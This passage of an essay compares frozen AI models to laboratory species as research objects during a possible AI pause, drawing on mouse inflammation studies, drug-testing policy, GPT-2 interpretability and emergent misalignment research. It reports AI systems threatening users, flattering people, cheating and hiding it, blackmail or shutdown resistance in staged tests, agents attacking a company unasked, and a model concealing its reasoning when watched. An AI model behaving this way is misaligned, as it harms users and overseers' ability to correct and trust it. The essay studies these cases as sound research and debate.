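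Even when animals have the right disease, they can also differ from patients in age, general health and how soon they are treated. Researchers have often tested stroke treatments on young, healthy animals, although most stroke patients are old and have other illnesses. In studies of cardiac arrest, animals received drugs after about 9.5 minutes on average, and patients after about 19.4. A drug that works only in the first ten minutes could therefore succeed in a well-run animal experiment but fail in patients. In such cases, researchers could predict human results better with the same species by using older animals or treating them later.

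### Do mice and people respond to injury in the same way?

Some failures may come from biology that no experimenter can fix. The most disputed example is inflammation, the body's response to injury and infection. By 2013, doctors had run nearly 150 trials of drugs meant to block inflammation in critically ill patients, and all had failed. Seok, Warren and colleagues (2013) asked in *Genomic responses in mouse models poorly mimic human inflammatory diseases* whether the mice used to develop such drugs respond to injury as people do.

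They had blood samples from 167 patients with severe injuries, 244 patients with burns and four healthy volunteers who had received a little endotoxin, the bacterial molecule that led Beutler's group to *Tlr4*. They also had samples from mice with similar injuries. The comparison went as follows:

1. They chose genes whose activity in white blood cells had at least doubled or halved in one of the human conditions. Of these, 4,918 had a mouse ortholog that the researchers had also measured.
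2. For each gene they calculated the largest change in each human condition and each mouse model.
3. They compared the changes using R², which is 1 if one set of changes perfectly predicts the other and 0 if it is no help. They also counted how many genes changed in the same direction, which would be about half by chance.

| Comparison | R² | Genes changing in the same direction |
|---|---|---|
| Human injuries and human burns | 0.91 | 97% |
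| Human endotoxin and human injuries or burns | 0.47 | 88% |
| Human conditions and mouse models | 0.09 at most | 47–63% |

The results from the different mouse models barely matched each other either. The finding attracted a lot of attention. Medical Xpress (2014) reports that Francis Collins responded with plans to develop "tissue chips" as an alternative to animals.

Takao and Miyakawa (2014) reanalysed the same data and reached the opposite conclusion in *Genomic responses in mouse models greatly mimic human inflammatory diseases*. They looked only at genes that had changed significantly in both species, and accepted smaller changes than Seok's group had. They found correlations of 0.43 to 0.68 between mice and humans, with 77 to 93 per cent of genes changing in the same direction. According to *Pick one* (2014), a blog post about the dispute, Takao and Miyakawa blamed the earlier result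 on "inappropriately biased methodologies".

The choice of genes explains much of the disagreement. Suppose 1,000 genes change in patients, but only 200 of them really respond in mice, 170 in the same direction as in people. Takao and Miyakawa's method would use only those 200 and give 85 per cent agreement. Seok's would also include the other 800, about 400 of which would appear to change in the same direction by chance. Total agreement would then be 570 out of 1,000, or 57 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they fall within the ranges that the two groups reported, so both calculations could be correct.

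The two groups used different statistics, which made their results look further apart. Takao and Miyakawa used Spearman's correlation, which compares the order of the genes from the largest fall to the largest rise. Seok's group reported a squared correlation, and squaring makes any number between 0 and 1 smaller. Squaring Takao and Miyakawa's values of 0.43 and 0.68 gives 0.18 and 0.46, which look closer to the Seok group's results, although the two measures still aren't identical.

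Takao and Miyakawa's choice of genes can't fully explain the agreement they found, because if mouse and human responses were unrelated, only about half of the genes that changed in both species would change in the same direction. But their method leaves out genes that change in patients but not in mice, so it can't show how much of the human response mice lack. The results from Seok's group are a better guide to that.

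A drug developer who has only mouse data needs to know how the genes that respond in mice will respond in people. Seok's group started from the genes that responded in mice as a check, and the correlations involving mice rose to 0.22 at most.

Weidner, Steinfath and colleagues (2016), in *Defining the optimal animal model for translational research*, used all the measured genes to avoid choosing genes by size of change. They grouped the genes into pathways (sets of genes that work together) and tested whether the same inflammatory pathways were affected in each pair of studies. The overlap was greater than chance would explain in 57 per cent of comparisons between a human study and a mouse study, and in 96 per cent of comparisons between two human studies.

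The mouse models differed widely around this average. Results from mice injected with the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* closely matched most of the human studies, as did results from mice with surgically punctured intestines that leaked bacteria. Results from mice given endotoxin through a feeding tube, or *Streptococcus pneumoniae* in the windpipe, did not. Weidner and colleagues applied Takao and Miyakawa's method to more of the data and found significant agreement in 121 of 137 comparisons, so the method was little help in separating good models from bad ones.

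Weidner's conclusion that some mouse models are useful and others aren't seems the most reasonable reading of the dispute. It still needs testing on new data, because the group identified the best models from the same studies it used to score them. Results for endotoxin also vary. *Transcriptional Response in a Sepsis Mouse Model*, a later study of cells from the abdomens of mice, found that the cells' response to endotoxin reflected the response in patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

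The two species do differ, whichever statistics one uses. Mice of most strains die only after a dose of 5 to 25 milligrams of endotoxin per kilogram of body weight, but 30 nanograms per kilogram can send a person into shock. The lethal dose for these mice is therefore at least 160,000 times the dose that can cause shock in a person. Gene activity also returned to normal within four days in the mice, but often took months to do so in the patients.

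Yet some of the apparent difference between mice and humans in this case may come from how severe the burns were or how varied the subjects were. Burns covered about half of the typical patient's skin but only a quarter of each mouse's, because mice with worse burns would die without intensive care. *Adding robustness to rigor and reproducibility for the three Rs* also calls it questionable to compare a varied group of people with a uniform strain of mouse.

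### Predictions that held

Research on antibodies that block TNF, a molecule that promotes inflammation, can count as both a failure and a success. The antibodies protected mice from sepsis but failed in patients with sepsis, as Warren and colleagues (2013) point out in *Reply to Cauwels et al*. Doctors now use them to treat rheumatoid arthritis and inflammatory bowel disease. Cauwels, Vandendriessche and Brouckaert (2013) had cited those uses as a success for mouse research in *Of mice, men, and inflammation*, although they agreed that mouse results don't apply directly to people. Harvard Medical School's *Of Men, Not Mice* reports that Seok's group warned against extending its result to other uses of mice.

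The work behind the 2025 Nobel Prize in medicine is a clearer success. In 1995 Shimon Sakaguchi described a group of mouse immune cells that stop others from attacking the body. Mary Brunkow and Fred Ramsdell were studying "scurfy" mice, whose immune systems destroy their own tissues, and in 2001 they reported that the cause was a damaged gene, *Foxp3*. They and others found mutations in the human version of the gene in boys with a similar, rare disease. Sakaguchi and others later showed that the gene controls the development of the cells he had found. According to *The push to end animal testing is gaining steam* (Christensen, 2026), hundreds of clinical trials now build on this research.

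In 1996 James Allison's group reported that mice could reject tumours after receiving an antibody against CTLA-4, a protein that restrains immune cells. Regulators approved a human version of the antibody to treat melanoma in 2011.

Animal studies can correctly predict that a drug will work but miss its side effects. The drug natalizumab worked well against multiple sclerosis in both animals and people, but the animal studies did not reveal a severe side effect that occurred in patients. A virus that rodents don't carry caused the side effect, so a larger or more careful mouse experiment would not have revealed it.

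These cases are famous because they succeeded, so they can't show how often mouse results hold in humans. But they suggest that mice may be more useful for learning what a gene or a type of cell does than for predicting how much a drug will help. The human genes that worked in yeast and flies fit the same pattern. A similar distinction may apply when researchers use an older AI model to learn about a newer one.

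### The move away from animal testing

American policy is now based on the assumption that scientists can often find better tests than animal studies. In 2022 Congress removed the requirement that drugs be tested on animals before they could be licensed. In April 2025 the FDA published a plan to replace animal tests of new drugs with other methods over the next three to five years, according to The New Republic's *MAHA Is Monkeying Around With Lab Rats*. These methods include computer models, organoids (small clumps of human cells that imitate part of an organ) and chips that hold living cells and copy conditions inside an organ.

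In March 2026 the FDA issued draft guidance on how companies should show that a new method is reliable. The agency's list of alternatives to animal testing includes studies in zebrafish and the roundworm *C. elegans*, according to RTTNews' *FDA Releases Draft Guidance On Alternatives To Animal Testing In Drug Development* (2026). Replacing animals can therefore mean using another model organism instead of a mouse or a monkey.

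In April the FDA announced that it had met its main first-year goals for reducing animal testing. According to RTTNews' *FDA Achieves Goals In Reducing Animal Testing In Drug Development* (2026), the agency justified the effort by saying that more than 90 per cent of drugs that pass animal studies never win approval, often because they prove unsafe or ineffective in people. That is a good reason to want better tests, but it doesn't show that organoids would do better, because any early test will seem to have a high failure rate if most new drugs don't work.

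On 21 September 2026 the FDA issued a rule that replaces "animal tests" with "nonclinical tests" in its regulations. The rule doesn't ban animal studies or change the standard of evidence (FDA, 2026). The agency will withdraw the rule if it receives significant objections.

In 2025 the NIH said it would stop creating funding programmes exclusively for animal models of human disease, and in 2026 it committed more than $150 million to alternatives, as The Scientist's *NIH Signals a Shift Away from Animal Testing With $150M Investment* reports. In September 2026 the NIH (2026) announced five more initiatives and called them its biggest push yet to move beyond animals. Its cancer institute and its heart, lung and blood institute now ask applicants to explain in the public summary of their proposal why any use of animals is justified, according to the Physicians Committee for Responsible Medicine's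 *Physicians Committee Applauds New Guidance on Animal Use From Two NIH Institutes*.

Some developers of the alternatives don't expect them to replace animals entirely. James Wells, who received part of the $150 million to grow stomach organoids, told The Scientist that organoids can't reproduce every aspect of a disease. But Donald Ingber, a pioneer of organ chips, says results in animals are wrong for people more often than they are right. Ineichen's figures neither confirm nor refute this, because so many of the treatments never had a fair test in people.

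RAPS's *Experts say FDA’s plan to reduce animal testing is already seeing success* reports that specialists see early benefits but expect difficulty expanding the new methods and getting other countries to accept them. *NIH Is Investing in NAMs, But Will Animals Be Spared?*, from the campaign group Rise for Animals, argues that without a count of the animals in laboratories, nobody will know whether the NIH's investment reduces their number.

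The FDA's rule concerns drug safety, so it doesn't affect most basic research on mice. The NIH's decisions have a broader effect because they influence which projects researchers propose.

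## Arguments for and against treating a frozen AI model like an organism

Mouse researchers have an advantage over people who study AI models, because humans will still be the same species when an experiment ends. A finding about today's best AI model may be useful only if it also holds for a newer one trained in the meantime. A research pause would remove this difficulty for a while, because nobody would be training the newer model.

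Laid out as an argument, the comparison between a frozen model and an organism goes like this:

1. Biologists kept making important discoveries about a few species for many decades.
2. They could do this because each species is very complicated and nobody fully understands it.
3. A frozen frontier model is also very complicated, and nobody fully understands it.
4. So researchers would keep making important discoveries about a frozen model during a pause.

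Complexity is a weak explanation for why some species remained prominent in research. A guinea pig is about as complex as a mouse, and the moth *Ephestia* is about as complex as a fly, yet the guinea pig and *Ephestia* lost their prominence. The species that lasted also had good tools, large research communities and people who brought new questions to them. A frozen model would need these too, so its complexity does little to support the argument that it would keep yielding discoveries.

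Even if the conclusion is true, a pause would make AI safer only if the discoveries came before it ended and held for the models that companies trained afterwards.

### Is there enough left to find?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think existing AI models already show enough unexplained behaviour to occupy researchers for decades. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues against building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. On the book's website, *Isn't it important to race ahead so we can do alignment research?* lists examples. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, threatened users. Other models have flattered people excessively, or cheated at tasks and tried to hide it. In staged experiments, some have resorted to blackmail or resisted shutdown. Yudkowsky and Soares say nobody can tell which of these cases should worry us, because nobody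 knows what was happening inside the models.

This list is in one respect better than the inventories of unknown genes, because each puzzle starts from behaviour that matters to people, whereas *E. coli* can live without most of its unexplained genes. But a puzzle can have an uninteresting answer, and several may share the same one, so the estimate of decades is a guess. Yudkowsky and Soares also call the current way of building AI a dead end for alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. They expect long study to explain the warning signs and reveal more about how intelligence works, but that would fall short of a method for making such systems safe.

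Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time couldn't act coherently on their own or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to doing experiments on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He thinks this has since changed, and calls current models "an almost endless gold mine" of insight.

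Brenner left *E. coli* for a similar reason. Bacteria have no nervous system, so studying them could not have shown him how one develops. By this test, an AI model is worth long study once it shows the behaviour researchers want to explain. Current models show much of that behaviour, but researchers can't use them to study behaviour that appears only in more capable models.

In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), Nora Belrose treats the years before 2020 as an earlier pause. Until OpenAI launched its language model GPT-3 that year, alignment researchers had no broadly capable model to experiment on. They worked on theory, argued about philosophy and occasionally ran toy experiments. Belrose thinks they achieved very little and sometimes misled each other. She adds that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, to which Yudkowsky and Soares belong, has admitted that its own efforts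 failed. She expects a new pause to bring another "winter", in which plausible but false ideas would survive because nobody could test them.

That history is good evidence that alignment researchers need something to experiment on. It is weaker evidence about a pause today, because researchers would still have many capable models to study. The small number of people working on alignment before 2020 may also partly explain the poor record. The closest parallel in biology is Beadle's work on the chemistry of genes, which went slowly in flies and much faster once he switched to a mould that suited the question.

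Belrose also thought GPT-4, the leading model when she wrote, had little left to fix. Users could trick it into writing harmful things, but she attributed this to gullibility, which even well-meaning people share. If she was right, researchers would soon have run out of alignment problems to study in GPT-4.

This is harder to say about the models of 2026. That summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, attacked the AI company Hugging Face although nobody had asked them to. Amodei cites the incident as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down. But it also supports Belrose on one point, because researchers could hardly have studied such behaviour in GPT-4.

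### The two objects compared

| | Laboratory species | Frozen AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Looking inside | Each tool reveals a part | Anyone who has the weights can read them all |
| Repeating an experiment | Individual animals and cells differ | The same input can produce the same computation |
| Change over time | Strains mutate and evolve | None, unless somebody retrains it |
| Variety | Endless mutants and wild relatives | One set of weights |
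| Reason to expect the same result elsewhere | Common descent | Similar design and training |
| Where people want to use the results | Often in humans, who stay the same | Often in newer models, which keep changing |

Belrose argues that AI systems are easy to correct, partly because a neural network is a computer program and whoever holds it can read and change every weight. In a human brain, electrodes reach only a tiny fraction of the roughly 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses.

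A calculation called backpropagation can find how each of a model's weights affects its behaviour. Let L measure something about that behaviour, such as how likely the model is to give a certain false answer, and let wᵢ be one of the weights. The derivative ∂L/∂wᵢ is the rate at which L changes as that weight changes. Yeast biologists had to delete genes one at a time, and a researcher who tested a billion weights that way would need about a billion runs. Backpropagation finds all billion derivatives with about as much computation as three runs. Replacing each weight with wᵢ − η ∂L/∂wᵢ, where η is a small number, then makes the false answer less likely.

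But researchers can know that a weight matters without knowing what it does. Yeast researchers had the same trouble when deleting a gene had strong effects that nobody could interpret. Each derivative also holds only for small changes and for the inputs the researcher tried. In the fixed-pool model, better instruments empty the pool of findings sooner, and full access would have the same effect. Researchers might therefore exhaust a frozen AI model much faster than biologists could exhaust a fly, unless the AI model's pool is larger.

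Copies of a frozen AI model don't have the differences in sex, litter or missing gene copies that caused trouble for the ALS researchers. Their results can still differ slightly because of rounding when many processors share a calculation. Most models also pick their words partly at random, though researchers who run a model themselves can switch that off. But a thousand runs of one model, like a thousand measurements of one mouse, can't show whether another would behave the same way.

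A frozen model is more like a single mouse, or a clone that never mutates, than like a species. It won't evolve a new trait on its own, as Lenski's bacteria did when they began eating citrate. Researchers can make mutants by switching off parts of the network or training it a little further. They will never run out of possible variants, but many may not be worth studying, as with combinations of yeast genes.

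A pause might also restrict this work. Its rules would have to allow retraining for research while forbidding retraining that makes a model more capable, and Belrose argued that alignment and capabilities are almost inseparable. She also expected governments to require advance approval for safety research, which would slow it down.

Unlike a fly, an AI model may recognise that it is being tested, which complicates tests of its behaviour. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, reports that OpenAI's model Astra could tell about half the time that it was in a test. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when testers told it that somebody was reading. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. Freezing a model helps in one way, because the model is never trained on descriptions of tests that researchers invent later,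 whereas the developer's next model may be.

### Relatives without a common ancestor

A fly gene and its human ortholog descend from the same ancestral gene, but the parts of two AI models usually have no common ancestor, because developers typically start each new model from random weights. If researchers find similar parts in two models, similar training on similar text probably produced them separately, much as evolution produced wings separately in birds and bats.

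A developer can, however, continue training from an old model's weights, which is close to real descent, or use text written by one model to train another. Belrose mentions a 2023 result in which researchers trained small models purely on text from a larger one. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wants to stop rivals from copying frontier models this way without permission. Models related in either way may share peculiarities, as related strains of *E. coli* do.

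Biologists, too, have to check whether a result holds in another species. Checking takes much less work with AI models. Kachroo's group had to build yeast strains gene by gene, whereas a researcher with access to ten models can run the same tests on all ten in a day. But researchers can only test models that already exist. Because species share ancestry, biologists have some reason to expect a result to hold in a species nobody has examined. AI researchers have less reason to expect a result to hold in a model nobody has trained yet.

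### A target that keeps moving

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, ranks models on an index that combines many tests. Its 2026 analysis of how long GPT-4 had led this index showed that the leading model changed about every seven weeks from 2024 to mid-2026. At that rate, the leader would change about 15 times during a two-year study.

Suppose a finding survives each change with probability q, independently of the other changes. After n changes it still holds with probability qⁿ:

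| Chance of surviving one change | After 3 changes | After 15 changes |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 97% | 86% |
| 95% | 86% | 46% |
| 90% | 73% | 21% |

These values of q are invented. Assuming independence is also too simple, because some new leading models differ little from the old ones, and a finding that holds through several changes may be of a kind that holds through them all. Even so, small losses at each step can add up to a large one over two years. Mouse findings don't lose value this way. The patients doctors hope to treat today have the same kind of immune cells that Sakaguchi described in 1995.

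During a pause that everybody observed, n would be close to zero. Rodriguez points out that companies could stop building more powerful AI while people went on using ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as before. Researchers would be studying the same models that people were using, so their findings would be useful straight away and wouldn't need to hold for any other models until the pause ended.

A frozen model's abilities would still change a little, even though its weights stay the same. Belrose notes that existing models become more capable as chips improve, because they can then try out many ideas and compare them before answering. Researchers would therefore have to repeat some of their tests.

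Better chips would matter even more when the pause ended. Belrose assumes that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 2.5 years, which makes it 16 times as great after ten years. At that rate, it would be about 1.7 times as great after a two-year pause (2^(2/2.5)). If companies could use all the added computing power at once, the first new model might differ more than usual from those researchers had studied. If only some countries paused, companies elsewhere would keep producing new leading models.

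### Stopping or only slowing

Slowing AI development would reduce the same problem without removing it. One proposal is to slow it enough that progress like that of 2025 would take five to ten years. If the leading model then changed five to ten times less often, it would change between one and three times during a two-year study instead of 15. Supporters say that with this approach, governments would not have to judge when to stop development and when to restart it.

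Critics of the idea answer that the right speed is just as hard to judge, and that a halt is simpler and so easier for governments to enforce. Some would prefer to stop until researchers understand the most capable existing models, allow a step forward, and then stop again. A frozen model would most resemble an organism under this arrangement, since nobody would replace it until the research on it had made real progress. But a species can stay useful for a century without anyone understanding it fully, so this rule could make each stop very long.

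Amodei wants to slow AI progress without stopping it. An earlier essay of his, *The Urgency of Interpretability*, compared that progress to a bus that people can steer but can't stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. So although he calls current models a gold mine, he still wants companies to keep training new ones.

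Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disagrees. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he proposes pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and then trying very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would let development resume only if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race ahead, and it would then proceed as slowly as possible without losing to China.

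### Decades against a year or two

Amodei writes that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. According to The Indian Express, he wants the time for operational excellence, alignment, testing and interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations. A year or two is very little time by the standards of biology. *E. coli* genes first mentioned since 1995 took about 15 years to accumulate ten full publication equivalents, and biologists needed about 20 years to explain the CRISPR repeats.

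However, findings in the fixed-pool model depend on laboratory-years rather than calendar years, so 500 groups working for two years achieve as much as ten groups working for a century. Experiments on AI models are also quick. A fly takes about ten days to grow from egg to adult, whereas an AI model can produce an answer in seconds, and researchers can run many copies at once. AI systems can also do part of the research.

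Some steps are harder to speed up, such as thinking of the right question or noticing that two results are connected. If these steps make up a share s of a project, and everything else becomes v times faster, the project takes s + (1 − s)/v of its original time. Take a project that would last 15 years at the pace of biology, and make everything else 100 times faster:

| Share of the project that can't be sped up | New length |
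|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9 years |
| 20% | 3.1 years |
| 50% | 7.6 years |

The project fits into a two-year pause only if this share is below about an eighth. Yeast research suggests that it may be larger, since better tools hardly shortened the early wait for papers on a new gene. But perhaps nobody was working on many of those genes for most of that time, so a large community with a deadline might do better.

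Lifland doesn't think researchers are only a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligent AI, even if AI systems speed up the work. He thinks many years of slowdown are necessary to make the risk very small. He could accept the weaker claim Amodei made in September 2026, that a year or two would greatly reduce the risk, but in November Amodei wrote that the right choices could make the risks very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

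The history of model organisms gives Amodei little support here. It makes an important discovery within two years plausible, but solving a safety problem requires answering a particular question. Fly geneticists made many discoveries in the decades after Muller began asking what a gene is, but other researchers found the answer by studying bacteria and phages.

Some of the measures now under discussion would also gain much less than a year. Amodei proposes a waiting period, initially of 60 to 90 days, during which companies couldn't use a significantly more capable new model to improve later ones. Lifland and his colleagues estimate the delays that such measures would cause:

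| Measure | Median delay |
|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months to full automation of AI research, and 3.5 to 5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| Waiting period of 14 days, which Anthropic is trying out | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks |
| Delaying one large training run by six weeks | 2 to 3 days to the arrival of dangerous capabilities |

The estimates come from a forecasting model, and Lifland stresses that the range of possible outcomes is wide. If the estimates are roughly right, researchers would have time during the waiting periods to finish some experiments, but not to study an AI model for nearly as long as biologists have studied model organisms.

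No one can be sure how long a pause would last, either. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett divides past moratoriums on technologies into those that ended quickly and those that became indefinite bans. His examples of short ones include the voluntary halt to recombinant DNA research in 1974, when biologists had just learned to combine DNA from different species. He thinks an indefinite AI pause would be substantially worse than a brief one. The uncertainty would also affect research, because a group that expects a six-month pause will choose safer projects than one that expects a ten-year pause.

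### Whether the old models will still be available

Researchers could return to the fly after its lull because people had kept the mutants alive. Model weights are easier to keep because they are computer files, which can be copied perfectly at little cost and don't pick up mutations as the *E. coli* deletion strains do. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, which protects them from routine deletion but not from the company's failure.

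A developer can preserve a model without letting anyone use it. In March 2023 OpenAI gave a few days' notice that it would close access to Codex, a model for writing code that researchers had used in many published experiments. After researchers protested, OpenAI kept access open for them. Without that access, nobody outside the company could have repeated those experiments, even if OpenAI had kept the weights.

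Outsiders usually can't see the weights of the most capable models either. They send in text and read the answer. Unless a company publishes the weights, only its staff have the full access that Belrose describes. Amodei proposes that every frontier company give teams of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic has begun doing so. These evaluators check safety practices and help assess alignment. The stock centre at Bloomington supplies flies to any laboratory that asks, but the evaluators don't supply models in this way.

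Unlike fly breeders, developers have reason to be cautious because a thief could use a powerful model to do serious harm. But the effect of easier access to DuPont's engineered mice suggests that restricting access also holds back research. If only a developer's staff and a few evaluators can examine the best models, a pause may produce fewer new questions than the same time spent on an organism that anyone can order by post.

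## What has been found by returning to older AI models

OpenAI released the language model GPT-2 in 2019 and published its weights, so anyone can download it, and researchers have been able to study the same unchanged model for seven years. Many of them use GPT-2 small, the smallest of its four versions, with 124 million weights. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) compares its role in research on language learning to that of guinea pigs and white mice in biology. GPT-2 small is open, easy to control and built like most larger models, so the researchers expect their results to transfer to those models.

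Biologists have similar expectations of the mouse and have to check them case by case. Research on GPT-2 and a few later models gives some direct evidence of whether a frozen model keeps yielding discoveries and whether those discoveries hold in other models.

### How GPT-2 chooses a name

GPT-2 reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads, the parts of the network that copy information from earlier tokens to later ones.

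The first step towards explaining these heads came from much smaller networks. In 2021 researchers at Anthropic trained networks with only two layers and found pairs of heads that complete repeated patterns. Suppose "Harry Potter" has appeared in a text and "Harry" appears again. The first head has already added to each token information about the token before it. The second, called an induction head, uses this information to find the token that followed "Harry" last time, and makes "Potter" a more likely prediction.

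Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 models through training. Induction heads formed early, just as the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. When the researchers changed the models' design so that the heads formed at a different time, the improvement shifted too. Disabling the heads in small models removed much of the ability. The evidence in large models was weaker, mainly that the heads and the ability appeared together. Induction heads were therefore a possible explanation for GPT-2's ability to learn from earlier text, which people had noticed when it came out three years before the paper.

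In November 2022 a group from Redwood Research, a non-profit laboratory, and the University of California, Berkeley, used induction heads to help explain a whole task in GPT-2 small. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied sentences such as "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a book to", which should end with "Anna". GPT-2 gives each possible next token a score called a logit. If the right name's logit is higher than the wrong one's by d, the right name is e^d times as likely. Over 100,000 sentences the average difference was 3.56, so "Anna" would typically be about 35 times as likely as "Tom". The group wanted to know which heads produced this difference:

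1. They ran the model on a sentence and then on a similar one with three unrelated names, which has no right answer.
2. They ran the first sentence again, but replaced what one head sent directly to the output with what it had sent for the second sentence. If the difference between the names shrank, that head had been helping. They called this technique path patching.
3. Three heads near the end of the network helped most. They copy a name from earlier in the sentence, so the group called them name movers.
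4. The group then looked for heads that influence the name movers, and worked backwards. Four heads steer the name movers away from the repeated name. Others, including two induction heads, detect that a name has been repeated.

The finished circuit, the set of parts that carries out the task, had 26 of the model's 144 heads. When the group replaced each remaining head's output with its average, the circuit kept 87 per cent of the difference between the names.

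The most surprising result was that disabling all three name movers at once reduced the difference by only 5 per cent, because other heads took over. Mouse geneticists had found the same thing when they knocked out a gene and a related one did its job. This spare capacity also made it hard to identify the whole circuit. A computer search found groups of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model differently, by up to 87 per cent of the original difference. The circuit therefore explains well what GPT-2 normally does with these sentences, but it is a poor guide to what the model can do when some of its heads are disabled.

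The group also used the circuit to predict when GPT-2 would fail. If the model picks the right name by avoiding the repeated one, repeating both should cause more mistakes. Adding a sentence such as "Anna had a good day" raised the share of cases in which the model gave the wrong name the higher probability from 0.7 to 23 per cent. Adding another mention of "Tom", the name already repeated, instead lowered the share to 0.4 per cent. The researchers admit that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit.

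A new tool, path patching, made most of this possible, and the group did not need a newer or more capable model. Earlier work on two-layer networks helped them recognise some of the parts, but the induction heads did something different in GPT-2 than in those tiny networks. In GPT-2, they signalled where the repeated name had appeared, which nobody would have known from the smaller networks alone.

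### Odd tokens and later returns to GPT-2

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) described a "previously undocumented failure mode" in GPT-2 and its successor GPT-3. The two models share a list of 50,257 tokens, and a few tokens, such as "SolidGoldMagikarp", made the models behave strangely. When asked to repeat one, GPT-3 might give a different word, avoid the question or insult the user.

The discovery was an accident. *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (2023) explains that the pair was grouping tokens by the numbers that GPT-2 and a similar model, GPT-J, use to represent them, and the same peculiar tokens kept appearing near the centre. This technique is old, so anyone with GPT-2's weights could have noticed the tokens in 2019.

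Readers of the original post, *solidgoldmagikarp plus prompt generation*, supplied most of the explanation in the comments. Some of the tokens were the usernames of prolific commenters in a Reddit forum devoted to counting. These names were apparently common in the text OpenAI used to make the token list but almost absent from the text it used to train the models, so the models never learned how to process them.

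Biologists also found the CRISPR repeats in *E. coli* by accident, while studying a neighbouring gene. The repeats led to a general discovery about bacteria, but the odd tokens are more like the *rph* mutation in the strain MG1655, which is a peculiarity of one lineage. Models with other token lists don't have the same problem with the same tokens, although their developers can make the same mistake. One reader also argued that the grouping near the centre was peculiar to GPT-2, which uses the same numbers to read a token and to predict it.

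After 2023 many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to split a model's internal activity into simpler parts called features. If x is a list of numbers describing the activity at one point in the model, the autoencoder calculates features f = max(0, Wx + b) and rebuilds the activity as x̂ = Vf + c. Training adjusts W, V, b and c to keep ‖x − x̂‖² + λΣfᵢ small. The first term penalises inaccurate copies, and the second penalises using many features at once. Researchers then guess what each feature represents from the texts that activate it most. In 2024 Leo Gao and his colleagues at OpenAI trained sparse autoencoders on GPT-2 small and the much larger GPT-4.

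In May 2026, *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* applied such features to the indirect-object task, the one with Anna and Tom. Its new contribution was to examine the sentences GPT-2 small gets wrong. The model completed 79.7 per cent of the task's sentences correctly, which left plenty of failures to study. The researchers chose the task partly because they could compare their results with the known circuit. In November 2026, *Same behavior, different mechanism* still used GPT-2 small, to study what a limited number of experiments can establish about how a network computes.

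All this attention has made the circuit less useful for testing whether AI systems can work out for themselves how a model does something. Its known answer makes results easy to check, but a system may recall that answer instead of working it out. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes an account of the circuit by GPT-5 that lists the standard heads and wrongly credits the work to Anthropic. GPT-5 was probably recalling what people had written about the circuit.

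### Emergent misalignment

In February 2025, Jan Betley and his colleagues reported a surprising finding about GPT-4o, which OpenAI had launched in May 2024. They fine-tuned the model, or trained it a little further, on 6,000 requests for programming help, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. Afterwards the model also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, including suggestions to use violence to make money quickly and calls to eradicate humanity. The researchers named this effect emergent misalignment.

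Betley's group discovered emergent misalignment by accident, according to Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* reports that experts in a preregistered survey failed to predict the result.

GPT-4o was less than a year old when Betley's group fine-tuned it, so this was hardly a return to an old model. Fine-tuning also meant that the model was no longer frozen. The altered copies are more like mutants of a laboratory strain, and AI researchers use the term "model organism" for a model they have deliberately given a fault.

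OpenAI's own researchers repeated the experiment within four months. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) got the same effect by training GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law, car repair and other subjects. They also produced it in o3-mini by rewarding wrong answers.

To find the cause, they used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. They compared each feature's activity before and after fine-tuning, picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most, and strengthened each one in the original model. One feature, which was most active in text by unpleasant characters, had an especially strong effect. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it made the fine-tuned versions behave better. Training on about 200 harmless examples also removed the misalignment caused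 by the insecure code.

Fly geneticists waited 13 years after finding the *period* mutants for a method that could isolate the gene, but in the AI case the method already existed when the puzzle appeared.

### How well the finding reproduced

Attempts to reproduce the finding outside OpenAI's models gave mixed results. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models on insecure code, and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. They trained every open model twice with different random seeds, the numbers that set the random choices in training. GPT-4o again became misaligned. Only two of the 12 open models, each with more than 200 billion weights, became misaligned with both seeds, and three others did so with only one.

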